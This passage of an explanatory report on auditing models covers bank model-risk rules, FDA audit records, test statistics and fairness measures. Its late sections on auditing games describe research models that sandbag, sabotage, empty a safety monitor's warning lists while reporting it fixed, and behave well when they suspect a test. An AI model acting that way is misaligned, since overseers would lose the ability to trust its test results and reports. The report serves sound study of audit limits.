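| Internal audit | A list of specific checks | A general duty to evaluate whether practices are rigorous and effective |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives the earlier size threshold as $1 billion, but the 2011 text sets no threshold. Smaller banks may still need the new guidance if they rely heavily on complex models.

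The OCC (2026) said the change was meant to "reduce unnecessary burden" and concentrate on the larger risks. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually. Revalidating a simple, stable model leaves a small bank less time to check the model that approves its loans. JPMorgan's review group was separate from the developers and still failed, which also supports the idea that structure isn't enough.

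Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds* objects that the new guidance lets management decide which models are material and gives internal auditors less leverage to insist on good practice. Its hosts contrast 109 pages of old OCC guidance with 12 pages of new. SR 11-7 was only 21 pages, so the 109 pages presumably refers to the OCC's examination handbook on model risk, which the agency withdrew on the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

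The promise of no criticism matters less in the worst cases, because a footnote in SR 26-2 lets regulators act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model risk management. The OCC used almost the same words about JPMorgan in 2012. The promise will matter more at a bank that has weak validators but has not yet lost any money. An internal auditor there could once point out that examiners might object, but now has to persuade management on the merits.

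The critics have the better argument about incentives, where the evidence of failure is strongest. SR 11-7 told banks to link validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. SR 26-2 is less specific, and refers only to conflicts of interest and "misalignment of incentives" between the groups that build models and those that validate them. SR 11-7 also singled out spreadsheets built by users as prone to error, as JPMorgan's turned out to be. SR 26-2 mentions spreadsheets only to exclude simple arithmetic in them from its definition of a model.

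The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. Banks must decide for themselves how to control generative and agentic AI. The agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI in the near future, but on 9 July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. If the bank in the example added a language model that summarised each applicant's bank statements for the loan officer, SR 26-2 would apply to the credit score but not to the summary, though a mistake in either could lead the bank to refuse the loan.

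## What do medical device rules show about records and who may read them?

American guidance on bank models is advisory, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) legally requires makers of medical devices to control how they design a product and to keep records of the work. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), Congress let the agency regulate design in 1990, after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of device recalls. Inspecting factories could not have prevented those recalls, because a device built exactly to a faulty design is still faulty. The FDA added requirements known as design controls to its rules in 1996.

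### Design controls and intended use

Suppose a company is building a classifier to detect hip fractures in X-rays. Under design controls, the company writes down what the product has to do (the design inputs), then produces the specifications and software (the outputs). Reviewers examine the work at set points. Verification checks the outputs against the inputs, for example by confirming that the software accepts images from every scanner listed in the inputs. Validation checks whether the product works for its users and patients. The company then transfers the design to production and must evaluate any later change before making it.

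Each step depends on the intended use, which is the purpose and the patients the maker says the device is for. A tongue depressor is physically much like an ice-lolly stick, but its maker sells it for examining throats. Riskier uses bring stricter controls. The tongue depressor is in the lowest of three American risk classes, and a deep brain implant is in the highest.

Suppose the classifier finds 95 of every 100 fractures, and three hospitals use it for different purposes:

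| Intended use | What happens to the five missed fractures | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Find old X-rays for a teaching collection | The collection lacks five examples | Whether the X-rays it finds really show fractures |
| Move likely fractures to the front of the radiologists' queue | Five patients wait longer, but a radiologist still reads every X-ray | How long the X-rays at the back wait on a busy night |
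| Send patients home if it finds no fracture | Five patients go home with a broken hip | The miss rate for each kind of patient, and whether anyone would catch a miss |

The classifier and its accuracy are the same in all three hospitals. But a company that validated it for sorting the queue has little evidence that it is safe for deciding who can be sent home, and a hospital could start using it that way without changing the code.

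### The design history file

The design history file holds the plans, reviews, test results, changes, approvals and other evidence that the company followed its design controls. It also contains a risk assessment, which the company updates as it discovers new risks. The FDA dropped the term in 2026, when it adopted the international standard ISO 13485, but the standard requires a "design and development file" that serves much the same purpose.

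A later auditor can use SMACTR's version, the algorithmic design history file, to reconstruct the main decisions. Suppose a patient with a deformed hip goes home with a fracture that the classifier missed. The auditor could look up which release of the classifier read the X-ray, whether its training data included deformed hips, whether anyone had tested it on them, and who approved the product. If the file shows that someone approved the product after a poor test result, the company needs to change how it approves products, but if the file contains no such test, the company needs to change how it looks for failures.

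The algorithmic file also has a more ambitious purpose than the original because it should show that the product fits the organisation's ethical values and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This is harder to document than a test.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts SMACTR for hospitals, mainly by giving tasks to users as well as developers. A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can decide which patients to use it on and who checks the output.

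The auditors begin with the system's intended use and its intended impact, meaning what should improve if the system works. For a hip fracture detector, the intended impact could be a shorter wait for surgery. They then map the software and the care around it, and collect the records. Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the complete training data, because a model's errors on its training data often have little to do with its errors in use. They prefer a datasheet and a way to run new cases through the model.

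Testing has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, the auditors look for common features among the model's mistakes. In subgroup testing, they compare error rates between types of patient or image. The third part is adversarial testing, as in SMACTR.

One member of the team tried the method on a real hip fracture detector, whose overall error rate was 2.5%. Hips with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, were unusually common among its mistakes. The auditors then labelled every abnormal hip in the dataset and found that the model got half of them wrong. An average can easily hide a problem like this. If one hip in a hundred were abnormal, an error rate of 50% on those hips and about 2% on the rest would still give an overall rate of 2.5%.

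A high score can also come from the wrong evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a model built to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.) A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

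Subgroup results need careful interpretation because the groups are small and numerous. If auditors run independent tests on 20 groups in which nothing is wrong, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a bad subgroup result as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

For the hip detector, they suggest changing the intended use to exclude deformed hips if further monitoring confirms the problem. This works only if staff can spot such hips before the software reads the X-ray, and the excluded patients might get slower care. Another option is a "hard stop", a minimum performance level that the hospital sets in advance. If the system falls below it, the hospital stops using it immediately, without debating whether the drop is serious.

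The hip audit shows that the method can find a serious weakness in a system that performs well on average, but one example can't show how often it would do so or whether patients would benefit. Liu and colleagues also don't settle who should do the audits, since few people have both the clinical and the computing skills, but they would like developers and hospitals to do them together.

### How one hospital group monitors its own AI

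At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, the developer and the user belong to the same organisation. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how its radiology team monitors 17 algorithms that the clinic built itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The monitoring is partly an ongoing audit of the kind Liu and colleagues proposed. The team has released algorithms since 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. Before then, it often learned about missing results from radiologists' complaints.

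The team now gets automatic alerts every day, looks for trends every week and reviews each algorithm every year. It separates technical failures, where the software produces nothing, from algorithmic failures, where the software produces something unhelpful, such as an outline in the wrong place.

The simplest check is to count how often each algorithm runs. The count fell to zero for two algorithms. One, which maps nerve pathways, stopped receiving brain scans after somebody changed the description attached to that type of scan. Changes to the computer systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate. The team retired the prostate algorithm because staff already had an alternative.

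Both algorithms normally ran about 30 times a week, so a week with no runs was a clear sign of trouble. The check is weaker for an algorithm that averages three runs a week. If its runs are independent, about 5% of weeks (e^−3), or two or three a year, will have no runs by chance.

One count rose because a new user was responding to body composition results while trying to use the results of a different algorithm listed on the same screen. A response can put information into a patient's record, so the team explained the mistake to the user and improved its training materials.

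The hardest problem was with an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. It often failed, and specialists then had to draw the outlines themselves, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. The team found the pattern only when it looked at the reports together in the annual review. The clinic had bought new CT scanners, and the algorithm could not process their largest images and thinnest slices. Some runs lasted over an hour before failing. The team stopped sending those images to the algorithm and began work on a new model.

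Cook and colleagues give good evidence that monitoring finds faults that no test before launch could have found, because the new scanners were not among those used to develop the algorithm. But the failures they describe in detail are mostly missing results. The clinic detects a wrong result only if a person notices and reports it, and it keeps the corrected outlines for only three of the algorithms. The account comes from the team that runs the monitoring, and it doesn't measure the effect on patients.

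### Why the FDA did not read internal audits

The Mayo team chose to publish its failures, but device makers could usually keep their audit reports from both the regulator and the public, because the FDA's policy was not to read them during routine inspections. It announced the policy for laboratory studies in 1978 and for devices in its 1996 rules. The FDA (2007) explained in a compliance guide that it wanted companies to carry out "candid and meaningful" audits.

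A company could generally keep its audit reports from the FDA, but the agency could ask it to certify in writing that it had done the audits and made any necessary corrections. The FDA could also read the reports in litigation, with a warrant, and in some investigations of clinical trials. It could always read records of product failures.

The new Quality Management System Regulation ended this protection for device makers on 2 February 2026. Many companies and trade groups had asked the FDA to keep it, and several argued that without it, audit reports might become less complete or less useful. The FDA replied that it wanted its rules to match those of other countries, whose regulators already read such reports. It also said that companies had the reports readily available, and that its inspectors could already see the related complaints and corrective actions.

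The FDA's answers respond well to the complaint about paperwork, but they don't address candour in audits. Its best point is that many manufacturers already show their audits to foreign regulators. However, it offered no evidence on whether those audits are as frank as the ones companies keep to themselves.

In the questions and answers on its *Quality Management System Regulation* page, the FDA says inspectors may also look at quality records from before February 2026. They may therefore read a blunt report that an auditor wrote in 2025 expecting no inspector to see it. Confusingly, the old policy was still on the FDA's website the day after the new rule took effect, with a note directing manufacturers to the new regulation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

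### The first inspections

The FDA has the right to read audit reports but won't necessarily read all of them. In *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), it tells inspectors to start from the product's risks and, in most inspections, to examine at least one topic in each of six areas. Internal audits are one topic among many, so an inspector could finish without reading an audit report.

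By early May 2026, the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, reports that risk management was the most common problem, followed by outsourcing and complaint handling. FDA official Keisha Thomas also said that inspectors need a reason to look at the audit files, such as a problem with risk management. The FDA's written answers don't mention this restriction, so companies may not want to rely on it.

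*QMSR Inspections*, by the FDA Group, a consultancy that sells audit services, adds that Thomas later described the problems as largely the same as before, in a different order. The FDA had also split corrective action into separate categories, so the old and new rankings are hard to compare.

The first two warning letters became public in August. Mullen and Petrikovsky (2026), in *The QMSR is Here*, report that one company, Linemaster, had a risk procedure that did not explain who was responsible or how complaints should feed into it, and that the other, Koven, had left potential risks out of its files. The second criticism is more demanding, because an inspector has to judge whether the list of risks is good enough as well as whether it exists. By their account, neither letter relied on an internal audit report.

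### Do open records make auditors timid?

Nobody yet has good evidence on this. At the May conference, a lawyer from Johnson & Johnson said the company was training its staff and being "more careful" with the language in audits, to present the context accurately. This could make reports more precise or vaguer. Eglovitch reports that another lawyer on the panel said clients had not raised the issue and it was too early to know.

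Consultants clearly expect some companies to be tempted to water down their audits. The FDA Group warns its readers against this, and advises them to fix the problems they find and record the fixes. It also says that a long run of clean audits may now make an inspector suspicious.

Researchers could test whether openness makes auditors timid by comparing manufacturers that already showed their audits to foreign regulators with those for which February 2026 was a real change. If it does, the second group should start reporting fewer or vaguer problems, while the first group's reports should change little.

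In an audit of an algorithm, the damage might be easy to miss. For example, a career break pushed 18% of applicants out of the ranking tool's top twenty, but auditors who expect a regulator to read their report might write only that the tool shows "some sensitivity to employment history". A rule that opened audits of algorithms could make such vague wording harder by requiring auditors to record each test, the number of cases and the result. Auditors could still avoid running a test that might embarrass the company.

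The FDA's old approach would avoid that pressure because the regulator would see complaints but not the 18% figure. The employer would certify that it had tested the tool and corrected any faults, but it would also decide what counted as a correction.

### Legal privilege

A company may worry more about lawsuits than about the regulator. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. In a 1981 case about the drug company Upjohn, the Supreme Court confirmed that this can include what employees tell the company's lawyers in an internal investigation. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If lawyers commissioned the audit of the ranking tool, the company might be able to withhold the report, but the hiring records and the tool itself could still be evidence.

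Privilege also limits how a company can use an audit. The company has to restrict who sees the report, which may keep it from engineers who could learn from it. It can lose the protection by sharing the report with outsiders, and it generally can't use a favourable report in its defence while withholding the rest. A company that runs every audit through its lawyers would find it hard to build the kind of open record that SMACTR calls for.

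Some companies have asked American courts for a broader privilege for honest self-criticism, with little success. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to do them, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. This directly answers the argument about candour, although the court relied on its own view of incentives rather than a study of audits.

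Congress created a narrower privilege for lenders in 1996. A lender that tests its own compliance with fair-lending law can keep the results confidential if it takes appropriate action on any likely violation. The test must produce new information, as when a bank sends in people posing as borrowers, so an analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify. It is less clear whether the privilege would cover a bank that ran invented applicants through its credit model. The requirement to act on violations makes sense for algorithms, because a company that found a fault and ignored it would lose the protection.

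### Reduced penalties for disclosure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, that lets companies avoid much of the fine for violations they find and disclose themselves. A company must generally disclose the violation within 21 days, correct it within 60 and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

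The EPA's fines have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by not complying. Suppose these are $200,000 and $50,000. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit and met the other conditions, the EPA would waive the $200,000 but could still collect the $50,000. If the company found it by accident, the EPA would waive 75% of the first part, leaving up to $100,000 to pay. The larger reduction rewards the company for having an audit programme. The EPA also says it won't routinely ask for audit reports, so a company can disclose a violation without handing over everything its auditors wrote.

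A similar policy for algorithms would need to define more clearly what counts as a violation. The 18% result is a warning, but it doesn't establish that the employer broke the law, so the employer might not know whether to disclose it or when the 21 days began. Retraining the tool and checking the new version could also take longer than 60 days. The EPA's policy reduces only the government's penalty, so rejected applicants could still sue under a similar scheme.

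The appeal of a smaller fine also depends on the risk of getting caught. A factory owner may expect an inspector to find a leak eventually, but an employer whose ranking tool passes over parents and carers may expect nobody to notice. That employer has little to gain from a smaller fine unless a regulator can test the tool independently.

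## What can an audit's tests establish?

Whether a regulator or the employer's own auditors test the ranking tool, the number and choice of test cases limit what the result can support. Suppose the auditors run 3,000 past applications through the tool to see whether it drops any employment dates, and it reads every one correctly. It might still fail occasionally. If it fails on a share p of applications, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is

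(1 − p)^n

A tool that fails 1 in 1,000 tests has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing 3,000 in a row. A tool that fails more often would be less likely to pass them all, so after 3,000 passes the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n. An employer that receives 200,000 applications a year could still be misreading nearly 200 of them.

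### How much a clean result is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to sets of harmful requests that developers use to check whether a chatbot refuses. If a chatbot refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 174. But a chatbot that gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 would still get through the whole set 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence that failures are not common, but it does little to rule out rare ones.

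Comparing the failure rates of two versions of a system takes many more tests than showing that one version's rate is below a limit. About 300 tests with no failures are enough to show that a failure rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, auditors would need about 3,700 tests of each version.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditors made their 3,000 applications by editing 300 originals ten times each, the ten versions of one application tend to pass or fail together. A common correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 530. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but a positive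 correlation certainly raises the limit.

Engineers have long used tests of this kind on mechanical and electrical parts. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass. If the product team can try the 3,000 applications in advance and adjust the tool until every date comes through correctly, the auditors learn little beyond how the tool handles those applications, so they should keep the test cases from the team.

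This arithmetic requires the numbers of tests and failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the report gives the number of tests and the rounding rule. It could mean no failures in 20 tests, or 4 in 1,000 rounded down. It also matters whether the report counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, in which the AI company Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of the 1,640 responses that was harmful, a figure closer to what users experience.

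Even 3,000 independent tests cover only applications like those in the sample. If every application in the sample came through the employer's website, the tests give no upper limit for how often the tool misreads a scanned CV. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. The real requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the tests resemble deliberate attacks.

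### Ratios and subgroups

Fairness audits often have to rely on much smaller numbers. Suppose that over several vacancies the ranking tool shortlists 60 of 200 applicants from one group (30%) and 24 of 100 from another (24%). The ratio is 0.80, exactly what the four-fifths rule asks for. To see how far chance could have moved it, auditors can calculate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

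√(1/24 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.21

The 95% interval then runs from about 0.53 to 1.20. The employer can truthfully report that the observed ratio meets the guideline, but the audit can't establish whether the tool's underlying ratio does. The data are consistent with anything from a tool that badly disadvantages the second group to one that slightly favours it. If the tool had shortlisted one fewer person from the second group, the ratio would have been 0.77, which is below the guideline.

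With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the interval would still run from 0.70 to 0.91. An auditor needs either a very large sample or a ratio far from the threshold to reach a firm conclusion.

Splitting the applicants into more groups creates the opposite danger, false alarms. With 20 groups, the chance of at least one is 64%, as in the medical example. Auditors can reduce that chance to about 5% by testing each group at the 0.25% level instead of the 5% level, but they will then miss more real problems. Suppose the tool normally shortlists 30% of applicants but only 20% of those in one group, and the auditors have 100 applications from that group. The stricter test cuts their chance of detecting this gap from roughly 60% to less than 20%. This is a good reason to keep the looser test and treat each alarm as a lead to investigate, as Liu and colleagues do.

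### Problems that remain in a larger sample

More applications won't help if auditors don't know which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose the tool shortlists 120 of 400 applicants who say they are in group A and 75 of 300 who say they are in group B, so the ratio of B's shortlisting rate to A's is 0.83. Another 100 people leave the question blank, and the tool shortlists 20 of them. If those 20 all belong to group A and the other 80 to group B, the true ratio is 0.59. If it is the other way round, the ratio is 1.19. Neither extreme is likely, but ten times as many applicants with the same shortlisting rates and share of blanks would give the same range.

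Software could guess people's gender or ancestry when they haven't reported it, but it may guess worse for some groups than for others. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) avoided this problem by testing how Twitter cropped photographs of celebrities, whose gender and ancestry are generally public knowledge. This gave better labels, but the results may not apply to the photographs most people post, which may differ from those of celebrities.

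An employer's records also can't show how many suitable people a tool rejected, because they don't include how those people would have performed. Suppose the employer follows the tool and hires 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of them do well. The tool missed 20% of the suitable people if 20 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well, and 80% if 320 would have. The employer's records would be the same in both cases, and collecting similar records for more years wouldn't help. The employer could estimate the share with a small experiment in which it hired 100 of the rejected applicants at random. If 10 of them did well, its best estimate would be that 90 of the 900 were suitable, which means the tool missed about 53% of suitable people (90 of 170).

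Using a system can also change the outcomes that auditors later compare with its predictions. If a hospital treats a patient early because an alarm went off, and the patient stays well, auditors working from the records may count the alarm as false.

A model can accurately predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, and still fail at the goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients therefore had more signs of uncontrolled illness than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have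 raised the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer found the same bias in a larger dataset, its own records of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with predictions of chronic illness, and using this target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The researchers could see the problem only because they compared the scores with something other than costs. Auditors of the ranking tool would likewise need evidence of ability that doesn't come from past recruiters' decisions.

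### When conditions change

A sound test result can stop being true. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed an algorithm that scores more than five million American veterans on their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Its formula did not change. Of the veterans with the highest 10% of scores in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalised or died within 90 days. In 2020, 14.3% were, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

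The cause was mostly outside the algorithm. In both years the algorithm flagged one veteran in ten, including about 48% of those who went into hospital or died. But the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0% during the pandemic, which is enough to account for nearly all of the change. There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, so an auditor who tested the algorithm just before its launch in January 2019 would have had little warning.

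Auditors who monitor only one measure may notice such changes late. In *Validation is not enough* (2026), Kopanitsa tracked four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation and found that calibration (whether predicted risks match what happens) often worsened before discrimination (whether the system ranks people in the right order). The bank's loan model had good discrimination but poor calibration. Missing inputs and late data gave earlier warnings than patients' outcomes, which took time to reach the records. Four anonymous systems in one organisation can't show how common the pattern is.

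Moving a model to a new site can affect its performance as much as the passage of time. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) recounts that the vendor of a widely used sepsis model reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. It also describes a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce the drop. Testers who examine only the model can't assume that its users will catch its mistakes.

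### Fairness measures that conflict

Even perfect records would not let an organisation satisfy every fairness measure, as the earlier example of two groups of 200 applicants shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Share of suitable people shortlisted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable people shortlisted | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 35% |
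| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 80% | 57% |

The tool meets "equalized odds", which *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines as equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. It still fails demographic parity. It also fails a third reasonable test, that shortlisted candidates should be equally likely to be suitable whichever group they belong to. Of the candidates shortlisted from group B, 43% are unsuitable, against 20% in group A.

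The conflict follows from a simple formula:

odds that a shortlisted person is suitable = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × odds that any applicant is suitable

The first factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 in both groups. The second is 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B, so the results differ. They would match only if the two groups had the same share of suitable people or the tool shortlisted no unsuitable people. If the employer instead shortlisted 100 people from each group to achieve demographic parity, at least half of those from group B would be unsuitable.

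Engineers can't fix this, so the organisation has to choose a measure. Yee and colleagues chose demographic parity for Twitter's photographs because, when a crop can't fit both people, neither is the correct one to keep. They also thought no such measure could fully capture the harm of a crop that demeans someone or changes the meaning of a user's picture. In hiring, the argument for equal error rates depends on who counts as suitable. If that label comes from biased records, the figures of 100 and 50 may be wrong.

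### Can auditors find flaws that somebody planted?

In a real product, auditors rarely learn how many flaws they missed. Researchers can measure this with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of doing whatever the automated scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even when that meant exploiting their errors. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. Because only one team had restricted access, differences in skill could also explain the result.

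People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents depended heavily on searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. Bricken and colleagues had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

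Auditors did much worse when another team was trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, had one team prepare five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do during tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours on the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly judging all three harmless models to be sandbagging.

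The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly, still no better than chance. However, retraining on a single correct worked answer to a test question was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which they had trained to perform normally when given a password, may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

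Models that make no effort to hide are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed its results classified all five models correctly in under two hours. On their own, the auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarised the conversations. In one conversation, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs to search for, then reported the problem as fixed.

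In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools across many kinds of flaw. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best extra tool, in which a second model wrote varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less, and they slightly lowered the average success rate on the hardest models to audit. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models might do better.

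The success rate also depends on how researchers plant the flaw. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest of the AuditBench training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in medical models: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor's success at finding them tracked how well the training had preserved the model's other abilities and its normal way of writing. In an older set of models, training had taught some to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, which made the hidden rule harder to find. Scores in an auditing game may therefore partly reflect side effects of the training that would not accompany a real flaw.

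These rates still give a rough idea of how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose auditors think there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw like those in AuditBench. If their method finds 35.5% of such flaws and never flags a sound model, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.645 ÷ 1.645, or about 39%. With the method that finds 58%, it falls to about 30%. Few people would approve a dangerous product at those odds. Kaur recommends that developers always run their tests on a model known to have the flaw and publish how often the tests find it, but reports that almost none do.

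### When a model recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. A language model can sometimes tell the difference, for example because a test scenario is too neat. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise behaves as it does with real users. Its failure rate in tests is then only (1 − r) times its rate in use, so after n clean tests the upper limit becomes

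(3 ÷ n) ÷ (1 − r)

If the model recognises 95% of the tests, 3,000 clean results support a limit of only 1 in 50, rather than 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the results support no limit, and running another 3,000 changes nothing. Auditors don't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

One of the conversations published by Treutlein and colleagues shows how this could happen. An employee who lacked the authority ordered one of the saboteurs to release another AI model outside the company. In its private reasoning, the saboteur considered that the order might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the reply would have recorded a pass. The researchers had trained this model to sabotage them, so the conversation does not show how often ordinary models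 reason like this. They had not trained any of the saboteurs to recognise tests, and they leave that harder case for future work.

Making the tests more realistic lowers r. Auditors can also read the model's reasoning where they have access to it. Retraining on a correct answer, as in the sandbagging game, helps auditors find out what a model can do. It is less useful for finding out what the model would choose to do, because training it to behave well changes the behaviour they want to measure.

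### What insiders can establish

Access to the code lets auditors settle some questions for every possible input. Suppose the ranking tool contains the faulty rule that rejects everyone who asks for a disability adjustment. An outsider who sent in 50 such applications and saw them all fail would have good reason to suspect such a rule, but an insider can read the code and know that it rejects everyone who asks. Auditors still need to test the part of the tool that was learned from data.

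Insiders have better information for those tests than outsiders do. Birhane and colleagues observe that outsiders may also face retaliation or attacks on their methods when they publish. An insider can check whether the test applications were also in the training data, whether the version under test is the one in use, and how many tests the team ran before it reported a good one. An insider can also open the training file and see what the model learned to predict. For the health software, the file would have shown that the model was predicting costs, where a doctor might have expected a measure of illness.

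The auditing games suggest that some kinds of access are more useful than others. Training data helped the teams and agents that looked for the hidden objective, and retraining the model brought out abilities that 160 hours of other work had not. Access to a model's internals helped less consistently. A company that wants to give its auditors a realistic chance of success should therefore let them search the training data and retrain a copy of the model, as well as test the finished model.

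Even with inside access, auditors can't see how rejected applicants would have performed, because nobody recorded it. But insiders can ask for an experiment to find out, such as hiring 100 rejected applicants chosen at random. An outside auditor can recommend this experiment, but only the employer can run it.

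## What happened when companies audited their own products?

Companies can run tests that outsiders can't, but few have published both what they found and what they did about it. A useful account of an audit covers what started it, what it found, what the company changed, and whether anyone measured the result. Twitter's audit of how it cropped photographs is especially informative because outside researchers tested the same software.

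### Twitter's first test of its cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine-learning model to crop photographs so that pictures in timelines would be a similar size. The model was trained on recordings of where people look in a picture. It predicted how strongly each point in a photograph would draw the eye, and the software cropped around the point with the highest score. If a photograph had one person at the top and another at the bottom, the cropped version might show only one of them.

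Twitter tested its image-cropping model before launch and found no bias. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), testers put two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: White and Black, White and Indian, White and Asian, and male and female. Twitter did not publish the method at the time, which it later called an oversight.

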